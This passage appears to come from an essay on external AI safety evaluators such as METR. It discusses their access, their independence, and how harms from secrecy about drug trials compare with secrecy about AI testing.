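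Employees also have to feel free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

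Even evaluators with good access can have more material than they can read, as regulators do with drug applications. The three researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

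Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison isn't perfect. Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement, which a bank can't do with its examiners. A bank regulator also supervises other banks, so it can recognise a danger it has seen elsewhere. METR will work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but its team at Anthropic works in isolation, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see its work. This protects Anthropic from leaks, but if the team discovers a dangerous test, its colleagues at OpenAI may not learn of it until METR publishes.

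### Which harms carry over

| Harm from secrecy about drugs | Does it arise with AI? | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| A company repeats another's harmful trial | Yes, though the victims are outsiders who never consented | Somebody has noticed the earlier harm, and another developer is about to run a similar test without proper containment |
| Patients take a placebo in a trial of a drug already known to work | Only in a different form | A developer hides a safety method that works, so users of other models go without it |
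| Researchers never learn how a failed drug acted | Yes, and it may be worse because outsiders can't remake a closed model | The developer has measured the cause, and nobody can find it by studying open models |
| Participants take risks for results that nobody else sees | Rarely | The test uses human volunteers |
| Doctors prescribe a drug whose harms the sponsor has hidden | Yes, for businesses and people who rely on a model | They can't find the problem by testing the model themselves |
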